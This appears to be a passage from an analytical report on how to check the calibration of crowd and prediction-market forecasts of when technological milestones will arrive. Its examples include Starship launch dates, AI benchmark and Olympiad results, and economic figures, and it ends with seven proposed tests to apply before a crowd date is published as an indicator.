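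Forecasting platforms can easily violate the second assumption. Suppose that in 2018 a platform asked mostly about distant milestones and in 2025 mostly about near ones. The new questions supply many events in the first year or two after opening and then drop out, so from the third year on only the old, slow questions are left. The resulting curve describes neither group, and the analyst should estimate separate curves for questions from different years. Moderators also violate the assumption if they annul questions whose milestones are running late, because the most delayed events then disappear from the data. Overdue questions that nobody has resolved are worse still, because the method assumes that the event in every open question has not happened. As a check, the analyst can calculate the result twice, counting disputed questions once as events and once as still open.

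The outcome values can also account for open questions. Suppose the curve for an open question has reached 0.2 today. If the forecast is right and censoring is independent, the eventual outcome value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1. Goldstein and colleagues explain how to divide such a question among the parts of the scale. If the scale is split into quarters, about 6% of this question goes to the first quarter, for the stretch between 0.2 and 0.25, and about 31% goes to each of the other three.

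This corrects the misleading result for the 1,000 milestones. At the start of 2032, the perfect crowd has 250 events in the first quarter of the scale, and dividing its 750 open questions equally among the other three quarters puts 250 in each. The crowd whose dates were too early has only 125 events in the first quarter, while its 875 open questions put about 292 in each of the others, so its error is visible as a shortage in the first quarter.

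The later quarters contain no evidence in this example, because the crowd's own curves determine how the open questions are divided. If three quarters of the outcomes are missing, three quarters of the scale may look perfectly even for that reason alone. Testing only the range that the questions have already passed through is safer. The analyst can measure each question's waiting time by the probability used up on its own curve instead of in years, and then calculate the Kaplan–Meier estimate as before. At 0.25 on this scale, 25% of the events should have occurred if the crowd is calibrated. For the crowd with early dates, 12.5% have occurred, and the test stops at 0.25 until more time has passed.

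## How crowd forecasts have compared with outcomes

Few questions about when a technological milestone will occur have resolved, so crowd date forecasts can be checked in only a handful of cases. Surveys and tournaments add some evidence, but they mostly asked about scores, costs or yes-or-no events. Space milestones have tended to come later than crowds expected, and AI milestones have tended to come earlier, at least since 2021.

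### Starship's slipping dates

ThirdEyeOpen (2021), in *When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?*, asked Metaculus forecasters when the booster that lifts SpaceX's Starship rocket would first fly. Between 2 April and 20 July 2021, 97 people answered, and their median date was 26 September 2021. The question resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the end of its range, and the booster first flew on 20 April 2023. When forecasting closed, the median forecast implied a wait of about ten weeks, but the actual wait was 21 months.

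Two other Starship questions have slipped while still open. One is Metaculus' *When will SpaceX Starship first successfully fly an external customer payload?* (2022). In late March 2025, its median was 12 September 2025 and its lower quartile was 7 March, which had already passed. Stale forecasts were making the median too early, and removing the probability on past dates moves it to about the end of January 2026. By mid-September 2025, the list of related questions beside ThirdEyeOpen's question showed a median of 7 August 2026, almost 11 months later than the unadjusted March median. The old median date had just arrived without the event, so waiting alone should have moved the median to the old upper quartile, 18 May 2026, which leaves less than three months of excess drift.

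In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will SpaceX's Starship carry a human to orbit?* was 7 June 2027. About nine months later it was 1 December 2027, a slip of six months. The passing of those nine months without a crewed flight accounts for at most about four months of the slip, even if the crowd had thought such a flight as likely in early 2025 as in early 2026. These two slips are weaker evidence than the booster's missed date because neither question had an outcome yet. All three questions also concern the same rocket.

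### AI milestones that came early

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) describes how participants forecast for four months, first alone and then in teams, with prizes for good written arguments as well as accuracy. They made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

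Superforecasters and experts forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts 8.6%. If the superforecasters' forecasts were calibrated, an outcome that early relative to their forecasts would occur on about one question in 43.

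Resolved date questions are subject to surprisingly-early bias. Forecasters in the tournament also predicted AI scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These questions came due whether progress was fast or slow, so they avoid this bias. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

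| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The three test scores differed from the forecasts in the same direction as the Olympiad result, so selection can't explain the whole pattern. But the four results are closer to one independent surprise than to four, because they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models.

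A crowd forecast from March 2025 was much closer. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of 21 November 2025 and gave about a 31% chance that it would happen before the end of July. They had the advantage of forecasting four months ahead instead of almost three years. Their question was also stricter because it required a publicly available model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold that July with models they had not yet released.

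The Millennium Prize Problems gave crowds a harder target. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before AI solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collected a much earlier date, and so did a play-money market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*

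| Forecast | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | – |
| Metaculus, by January 2025 (14 forecasters) | December 2033 | 39.3% |
| Metaculus, by July 2025 (16 forecasters) | July 2036 | 27.8% |
| Metaculus, by June 2026 (17 forecasters) | December 2035 | 26.5% |
| Play-money market | March 2034 | 31% |

Every median was at least seven years too late. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance by 2040, although that question also counted solutions to which AI had contributed substantially.

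The Metaculus dates look less bad given the question's exact terms. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, which could take years. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 26.5% probability to this happening before 2030, so it would be unremarkable if it did. The question's range also starts in 2030, so forecasters could not distinguish a solution in 2026 from one in 2029.

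In the first half of 2025, the Metaculus date moved two and a half years later, further from the actual outcome. A very small number of people could have caused this, because the newest two forecasts in a crowd of 16 hold 29% of the weight. If the two people who joined gave almost no chance to a solution before 2030, they would account for the entire fall in the crowd's probability of one, from 39.3% to 27.8%.

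Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, where 75 of them gave a 0.8% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. But a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would have done just as well, so this result is not evidence of skill at predicting when the event will happen. In November 2025, the crowd on a question by isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI.

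Fusion has one early case too, the unscored ignition question, where the laser result came about 15 months before the crowd's date.

### The same survey in 2016 and 2022

In Grace's 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found six that were too early and six that were too late. The dates that were too early include those for milestones that were still overdue, so the comparison does not favour milestones that arrived early. The researchers predicted the right year, 2023, for the school essay.

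Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, mostly of different people. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. None could have been late yet, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the second survey was 2024. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey began, and ChatGPT achieved another five when it came out three months after the survey ended.

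The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They also predicted that AI would beat top professionals at poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019. Alexander suspects something like Platt's law, in which people name a wait based on how hard a task sounds, whatever the year. The same answer of "six years" would then look accurate if given in 2016 but wrong if given in 2022.

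Alexander acknowledges that the grading is uncertain. Two milestones, transcribing speech and building 3D models from video, count as achieved in the 2016 comparison but unachieved in the 2022 one. The researchers also predicted the order of achievements poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. In both surveys they expected AI to succeed early at the video game Angry Birds, but it still had not beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote.

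### Is a Brier score of 0.207 near chance?

In March 2023, Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions and 0.237 on those in the artificial intelligence category, according to the site's public track record. Grilo, who collected these figures for the study of movement described earlier, judged the AI forecasts close to random, since always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

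Metaculus replied that 0.237 came from a small subset. Its own review covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions from four AI categories, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and arrived at 0.207. It made three arguments that this is well short of chance:

- Random guesses between 0% and 100% score 0.33 on average.
- Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%, so a middling score may only mean that the questions were hard.
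- When Metaculus simulated outcomes for the 64 questions on the assumption that the crowd's forecasts were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

The simulation shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out moderate errors. About 36.5% of the questions in the artificial-intelligence category had resolved "yes", and a stricter baseline, forecasting that figure every time, would have scored 0.232. The 0.237 is slightly worse, while the 0.207 on the larger set is about a tenth better. This baseline is a little unfair to the crowd because nobody knew the share of "yes" answers in advance. A reasonable conclusion is that the crowd knew something about AI, but much less than about other subjects.

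Alexander reports a similar gap in Grilo's data, using Laplace's rule of succession as the baseline. Metaculus beat the baseline by 1.25 points over 1,373 questions on all subjects and by 0.88 points over 56 questions on AI. Forecasters could be just as skilled on AI and still show this gap if the AI questions were harder.

Metaculus did better on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities. The community prediction had an average CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over each question's range. When the questions were repeatedly resampled, the crowd did as badly as the even spread less than 0.1% of the time. This is the closest the review came to testing date curves, but an even spread is easy to beat when a range covers decades. All 88 questions had resolved, so any date questions among them were a selected sample. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the review,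 added in the discussion that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions of this kind.

### Forecasts one year ahead

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, whom AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half of the 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

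| Measure | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
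| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because, some weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and AI Digest updated its reference figures.

The large error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct starting figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times. The same respondents overestimated public worry about technology, so they weren't too cautious about everything to do with AI.

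Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. Todd recalls expecting a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The score reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

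### Does the error run in one direction?

In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in clean technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A crowd that expects costs to fall too fast will also predict dates that are too early for milestones that depend on those costs.

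Adding two years to every crowd date would have improved the booster forecast but made the Olympiad and Millennium forecasts worse, which counts against a single bias that makes people expect all technology too soon. Forecasts about rockets and carbon capture may run early because machinery has to be financed, built and tested in sequence, so a delay at any step holds up the whole project. AI benchmarks are less constrained in this way. This explanation is plausible, but a few clean-energy quantities and one rocket are too little evidence to establish it.

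The direction of error in AI forecasts has varied by period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats underestimates from 2021 to 2024 as a consistent pattern. However, the 2016 survey had no clear tilt, and forecasts on the Metaculus questions that Dillon studied had overestimated progress. The shift toward underestimates came with the large language models of the 2020s. According to Todd, forecasters in early 2025 did not know whether AI would keep to the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the old one, and many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. They were still reasonable, because they would have been equally far off in the other direction if progress had slowed.

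### From near questions to distant dates

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. The wait for most milestones is much longer than 300 days, so a platform's good record on questions lasting months may not support its dates for milestones decades away.

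Records of long-range forecasts are scarce. In 2023, Grilo found only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts from five years before they resolved. Dillon collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists record and judge their own predictions, but only 1,369 were for more than five years ahead. Those had a better average Brier score than forecasts for under a year, 0.140 against 0.162. Distant events are not easier to foresee, so the long-range questions were probably easier ones, with more outcomes that almost everyone thought improbable. On Metaculus, scores were worse at longer range, 0.151 within a year and about 0.17 beyond it.

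The 2022 tournament tested the link more directly by comparing people's accuracy on resolved questions with their views about the long run. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, the comparison used estimates of risk rather than predicted dates, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

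Superforecasters and experts in the tournament scored almost the same on the resolved questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those.

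Forecasters' records in a subject may be a better guide to their accuracy in it than their overall records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests tracking which groups best predict AI over six to 24 months and giving their long-range forecasts more weight. It describes contests in forecasting AI benchmark scores that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress by the widest margin. A year later, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

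That ranking would favour the Metaculus crowd's date over the tournament's. Hadshar reports that in October 2022 the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, under criteria that fell between those of Metaculus's two general-AI questions, whose medians were 2028 and 2040. The AI experts gave 2046, but there were only nine of them. The superforecasters' long-range forecasts were also unstable. In the tournament they gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of general AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance of general AI by 2070, under a definition based on replacing human labour.

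The people who predict benchmarks best may not predict general AI best. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as people who expected such machines later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about general AI because they disagree about how much the tests measure, and their accuracy on benchmarks can't settle that disagreement.

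The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts a 9% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists.

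## What a crowd date must pass before it is published as an indicator

Crowd dates have too short a record to show that any one of them is reliable, yet publishers already present crowd numbers to people who plan around them. When Metaculus hosts a forecast of the Moon landing, it claims little more than that about a hundred people hold these views and that it has combined them in a certain way. Anyone who wants to rely on the date can study the curve and the comments. People act on an indicator without examining how it was made, so whoever publishes a date as one also claims that it measures the event readers care about and that a change in the number reflects a change in the event's prospects. If the indicator slips by four months, readers will take it as news about the Moon programme, even though a few new forecasters may have caused the change.

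### Crowd numbers already in use

Metaculus began publishing "indexes" in January 2025 for subjects too vague to put in one question. An index combines forecasts on several precise questions into one number between −100 and 100 (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). Its author gives each question a weight and decides whether a "yes" should raise or lower the total. By 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on how fast society adopts AI (21 questions), readiness for general AI in 2030 (8) and threats to American democracy (40). The readiness questions came from a workshop in November 2024, where participants each named three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before general AI. They then cut the list to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among them to set the weights. Hickman acknowledges that weights may be "vibes-based" and hopes readers will dispute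 them.

An index made of questions with deadlines can fall without bad news, which complicates Hickman's reading of a rise in the readiness index as a sign that forecasters think things look better for 2030. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* planned to add a question on whether a global treaty on sharing the benefits of AI would exist before 2 January 2030. Suppose forecasters give such a treaty a 40% chance with three years left. Assuming a constant hazard, the chance should fall to 29% after a year without a treaty. If "yes" counts as 100 and "no" as −100, that part of the index drops from −20 to −42, and the whole drop is expected drift.

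Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* comes closer to being a full indicator. It forecasts American employment, wages and hours for 2027, 2030 and 2035, updates with each new forecast, and shows only medians on its main page. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* recommends it to policymakers, educators and employers, and contrasts a crowd forecast of about 3% fewer jobs by 2035 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% more. The quartiles make that contrast much weaker. On 5 December 2026, the hub's statistics page gave a median fall of 2.2%, with quartiles at an 11.3% fall and a 4.5% rise, so the official projection lies within the middle half of the crowd's distribution.

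Charts of AI timelines have a similar problem with dates. The 80,000 Hours review includes a graph with a caption that puts general AI five years away, based on the "mean" Metaculus estimate. The text on the same page describes the series as a median and gives the estimate as of February 2026 as 2033, seven years away. The page warns about the definition behind the number, but anyone who copies the chart gets an outdated estimate that could be a mean or a median.

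Market odds reach far more people. In December 2025 CNN became the first big news organisation to make Kalshi's prices part of its journalism, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) lists similar deals between Kalshi or Polymarket and CNBC, Dow Jones, Yahoo Finance and the newsletter platform Substack. Kalshi also supplies data to Google, as DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Deal With Dow Jones Brings Data to WSJ, MarketWatch, Barron’s* reports. Viewers usually see only a percentage. Public Notice's *How Kalshi infects the news* describes a CNBC interview on 26 June 2026 in which producers showed a candidate's 9.5% chance of becoming governor of California with a code that viewers could scan to reach Kalshi. The hosts didn't mention CNBC's commercial deal with Kalshi.

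In *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, Subramaniam Vincent asks whether the media should call prediction market odds probabilities. The difference between a price and a probability is probably small for an election a few months away, but it may be large for a milestone in the 2040s, because traders have little reason to lock up money for decades to correct a price.

### Market prices as an official benchmark

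The best evidence for treating market data as a benchmark comes from a Federal Reserve staff paper. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) turned Kalshi's contracts on American economic figures into daily probability curves. If a contract that pays when the interest rate ends above 4% trades at 40 cents, and one for above 4.25% trades at 22 cents, the implied chance of a rate between the two is 18%. When a contract didn't trade on a given day, they used its last price. They built each curve outwards from its most likely value so that old prices in the tails could not distort the middle.

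They compared the curves' medians with the usual forecasts just before each figure came out. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Figure | Usual forecast | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 (Bloomberg survey) | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 (Bloomberg survey) | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 (Bloomberg survey) | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.010 (futures prices) | 0.000 |

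Kalshi did better than the survey on headline inflation, though only at the 10% significance level, and about as well on core inflation and unemployment. The perfect score on interest rates depends on a single decision in September 2024, when traders gave more weight to a half-point cut than to a quarter-point one and the Fed cut rates by half a point.

Diercks and colleagues also checked where each outcome fell on its curve, a calibration test that suits date questions too. They judge the curves to be fairly well calibrated, which is a little generous. For unemployment and headline inflation, tests of whether outcomes were spread evenly across the curves' percentiles gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.06, both on the day of release and 28 days earlier. Low readings were more frequent than the prices implied, perhaps because traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times. For core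 inflation and interest rates, the p-values were 0.20 or higher.

The paper tests accuracy only up to 160 days ahead. The government releases inflation figures every month, so a few years of prices yield dozens of outcomes, while a question about the first fusion plant yields only one, perhaps in 2045. The paper therefore supports using Kalshi as a benchmark for next month's inflation, but its findings don't apply to the dates of distant milestones.

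The Federal Reserve has not adopted Kalshi's prices as an official benchmark. The Fed staff paper on the prices includes a notice that staff research is preliminary and does not imply agreement by the Board, although Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) treated the paper as an endorsement of the exchange. DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* discusses the paper alongside an analysis from CEPR, a network of economists, which advised treating the prices as useful signals rather than precise forecasts.

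### Rules for unfinished statistics

In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) provides a temporary label for figures that are useful but still being tested. A release with this label must open by explaining the methods, the quality of the figures and how users are involved. The producer must also publish a development plan that covers who is doing the work, why, what it includes and when it should end.

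According to its *How to interpret official statistics in development*, the UK's Office for National Statistics typically uses the label "official statistics in development" while it is still testing a figure's quality, its volatility and whether it meets users' needs. The producer must already be satisfied that the figures are a meaningful estimate of the subject. Otherwise, the Office for Statistics Regulation wants them issued as methodological research, outside official statistics, or dropped. The plan must include evaluation dates and criteria for deciding whether the quality is sufficient.

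A crowd date can satisfy most of these rules with good documentation, but the requirement of a meaningful estimate is harder to meet. If the date on the weak general-AI question partly measures how long people will wait for somebody to run an Atari test, it is not an estimate of when AI will reach that level. Under the British rules, it would then be a research output.

### Seven tests

There is no agreed standard for crowd dates. Two of the tests, coverage and the comparison with a constant hazard, have published precedents. The other five are proposals assembled from published work, and the cut-offs for all seven are matters of judgement.

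| Test | What to calculate | What failure looks like | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | How often independent judges agree on sample cases | Agreement below 90%, or changed criteria | Proposal |
| 2. Coverage | Share of outcomes before, between and after the quartiles, at a fixed horizon | Significantly less than half between them (33 or fewer of 85 independent questions), or one side much fuller than the other | Published |
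| 3. Excess drift | Average gap between new and aged threshold probabilities, over many pending questions | A 95% interval that excludes zero or extends beyond 5 points either way | Proposal, from published tests of revisions |
| 4. Past dates | Height of the cumulative curve today | More than 2% | Proposal |
| 5. Stability | Median date without the newest and without the most active forecasters | A shift of more than a quarter of the distance between the quartiles | Proposal, from published leave-one-out checks |
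| 6. Coherence | Difference from related questions | A mismatch too big for skew or the averaging method to explain | Proposal |
| 7. Skill | Score compared with a constant-hazard rule | No improvement on the rule | Published for market prices |

The definition comes first because the rest of the tests mean little without it.

### Is the milestone well defined?

To test a definition, the publisher can write 20 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including borderline ones, and ask five people who have seen only the criteria whether each one counts. For a fusion milestone, the cases might include a plant that feeds the grid for a week and then closes, and one that sells heat but no electricity. If the five disagree on more than two or three cases, some of the movement in the date will come from forecasters changing how they read the question. One commenter on *Broad timelines* expects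 people to argue for years over whether AI could take over from humanity, as they already argue over whether general AI exists. Forecasters who give a date for such an event are partly predicting how that argument will go.

The question's wording also has to stay fixed, and someone has to resolve the question on time. The title of the weak general-AI question has changed since 2020, and the person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions left dozens of them unresolved long after they were due.

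A clearly defined question can still be the wrong one for the reader. 80,000 Hours finds the stronger general-AI question too strict because it requires robotic skill, and too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. A model could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs, so someone planning for the automation of office work shouldn't use the forecast date, even if forecasters agree on what the question means.

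### Coverage, and how many questions it takes

Half of all outcomes should fall between the quartiles of their forecasts. To measure this fairly at a horizon of three years, an analyst takes every date forecast made at least three years ago whose upper quartile was no more than three years after the forecast was made. All of those upper quartiles have now passed, so each event can be classed as before the lower quartile, between the quartiles, or after the upper quartile, with pending events counted as after. Because the selection uses only the forecasts, it doesn't favour milestones that came early.

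Suppose the crowd's curves are too narrow and only 35% of outcomes fall between the quartiles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of condemning a sound crowd, the analyst needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)) / (0.50 − 0.35)]² ≈ 85

independent questions. The 1.96 sets the 5% risk and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance. With 85 questions, the crowd fails if 33 or fewer outcomes fall between the quartiles. With 40 questions, a crowd whose true coverage is 35% would get through more than half the time, so a pass on a small sample says little. A milder fault needs far more data: telling 45% coverage from 50% takes about 780 questions.

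Milestones in the same field also tend to come early or late together. If the questions form clusters of ten, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2, each question carries less information and the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes about 240 questions in 24 clusters. Cluster size matters as much as the correlation. If all 85 questions were about AI and had the same correlation of 0.2 with one another, they would provide about as much information as five independent questions.

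No published study of date questions comes close to these numbers. Dillon had 41 date questions on AI, of which seven had resolved, and Metaculus's review of its AI forecasts had 88 questions, counting dates and quantities together. A platform could reach 240 by pooling questions on rockets, energy, medicine and computing, but it would then be testing how well its forecasters predict technology in general.

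The analyst should report the shares of outcomes that come before the lower quartile, between the quartiles and after the upper quartile, because the middle share isn't enough by itself. If the shares are 10%, 50% and 40%, the coverage is perfect but the crowd's dates are too early.

### Drift, past dates and unstable crowds

Suppose that over a year the threshold probabilities of 60 independent pending questions end up an average of 4 points below their aged values, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval for the average gap is about −7.8 to −0.2, so the crowd fails the test for excess drift. If the average were zero, the interval would extend about 3.8 points either way, and the crowd would pass. With only 20 questions, it would extend 6.6 points either way, too wide to pass even with an average of zero.

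The probability a forecast puts on past dates can be checked without data from other questions. Under a constant hazard with a median ten years away, each percentage point on past dates makes the median about 1.7 months too early, so a limit of 2% keeps the error under four months. The March 2025 forecast for Starship's first outside payload had at least a quarter of its probability on past dates and would have failed. The publisher could repair such a curve by removing the part on past dates and rescaling the rest, but should then publish the repaired curve every time, not only when somebody notices the problem.

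For the stability test, the publisher recalculates the median without the 5% of forecasters who forecast most recently, and again without the ten who revise most often. The second check matters because people who revise every week are always among the most recent. The hub's question on employment in 2035 had 61 forecasters in December 2026. Five Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records, predict on the hub's questions. If those five were the last to forecast, they would make up 8% of the crowd but hold about 31% of the weight on that question. They may well be the best people to listen to, but readers should know that a small panel has that much influence on the "crowd" forecast.

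### Why medians need not add up

It is hard to judge whether crowd forecasts are coherent. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared Metaculus's two general-AI questions when their medians were April 2026 and January 2031, about 57 months apart. The median forecast on a third Metaculus question, about the time between the two milestones, was 25.8 months.

One forecaster with consistent beliefs can give answers like these. Suppose the forecaster thinks three futures equally likely.

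| Future | Weaker milestone | Stronger milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| C | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
| Median | 2028 | 2036 | 2 years |

The two median dates are eight years apart, but the median gap is two years, because both median dates come from future B and the median gap comes from future C. The difference between two average dates does equal the average gap, but an average can't be calculated for a date question with an open upper bound. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* also pointed out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Other commenters suggested that different people had answered the three questions, or that some had forgotten to update their forecasts.

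The 2026 readings allow a rough check of whether the two date forecasts agree with the forecast of the gap between them. In July the weaker question's median was about 13 months away, and Metaculus gave a median gap of 28.1 months. If both waits have constant hazards and the gap doesn't depend on when the weaker milestone comes, the stronger milestone's median should be about 35 months after the weaker one's. A wider curve for the gap, fitted to its published quartiles of 8 and 117 months, gives about 40 months. The two published medians were 38 months apart, so the three forecasts fit together well, even though only 357 people had forecast the gap and about 1,800 or 1,900 had forecast each date. The earlier readings fit less well, because under constant hazards a median gap of 25.8 months would put the two medians less than 40 months apart, and they were 57 months apart.

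A publisher can run simpler checks on the curves. The probability a date question gives for a milestone arriving by a deadline should roughly match the forecast on a yes-or-no question with the same deadline, after allowing for Metaculus's use of averages for one and medians for the other. If one milestone includes all the requirements of another, its cumulative probability must never be higher than the other's. Metaculus's stronger general-AI question omits the weaker one's Atari game, so a crossing of those two curves would be suspicious but not impossible.

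### Beating a constant hazard

The last test is whether the crowd improves on a rule that anyone could apply. The rule gives every question the same constant hazard, estimated from how often comparable milestones happened in earlier years. The only later change is to remove dates that have passed.

Suppose the earlier record suggests a hazard of 10% a year, so the rule gives each of 100 milestones an 18% chance of happening within two years. If 20 happen, the rule's Brier score is 0.160. The crowd gave 40% to 30 of the milestones, of which 14 happened, and 10% to the other 70, of which 6 happened. Its score is 0.131, about 18% better. A crowd that gave every milestone 18% would match the rule. It could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as an indicator, because it couldn't tell a near milestone from a distant one.

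Even with thousands of daily observations, Fan and colleagues could not rule out that Polymarket prices did no better than a constant daily probability. A platform with a few dozen resolved date questions will find it even harder to show skill. The constant probability has to be estimated from data available when the crowd made its forecasts, because estimating it from the outcomes gives the rule an unfair advantage.

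### Can anyone calibrate a forecast of a one-off event?

General AI will arrive at most once, and no arrival date can show whether a forecast of a 25% chance by 2028 was right. Critics therefore object that calibration has no meaning for such an event.

No single forecast can be calibrated, whether it is a crowd date or the chance of rain tomorrow. Calibration applies to the process that produces the forecasts, which means the same platform, kind of forecaster and way of combining answers. If 240 other dates from that process have the right coverage, that is a reason to trust the next one.

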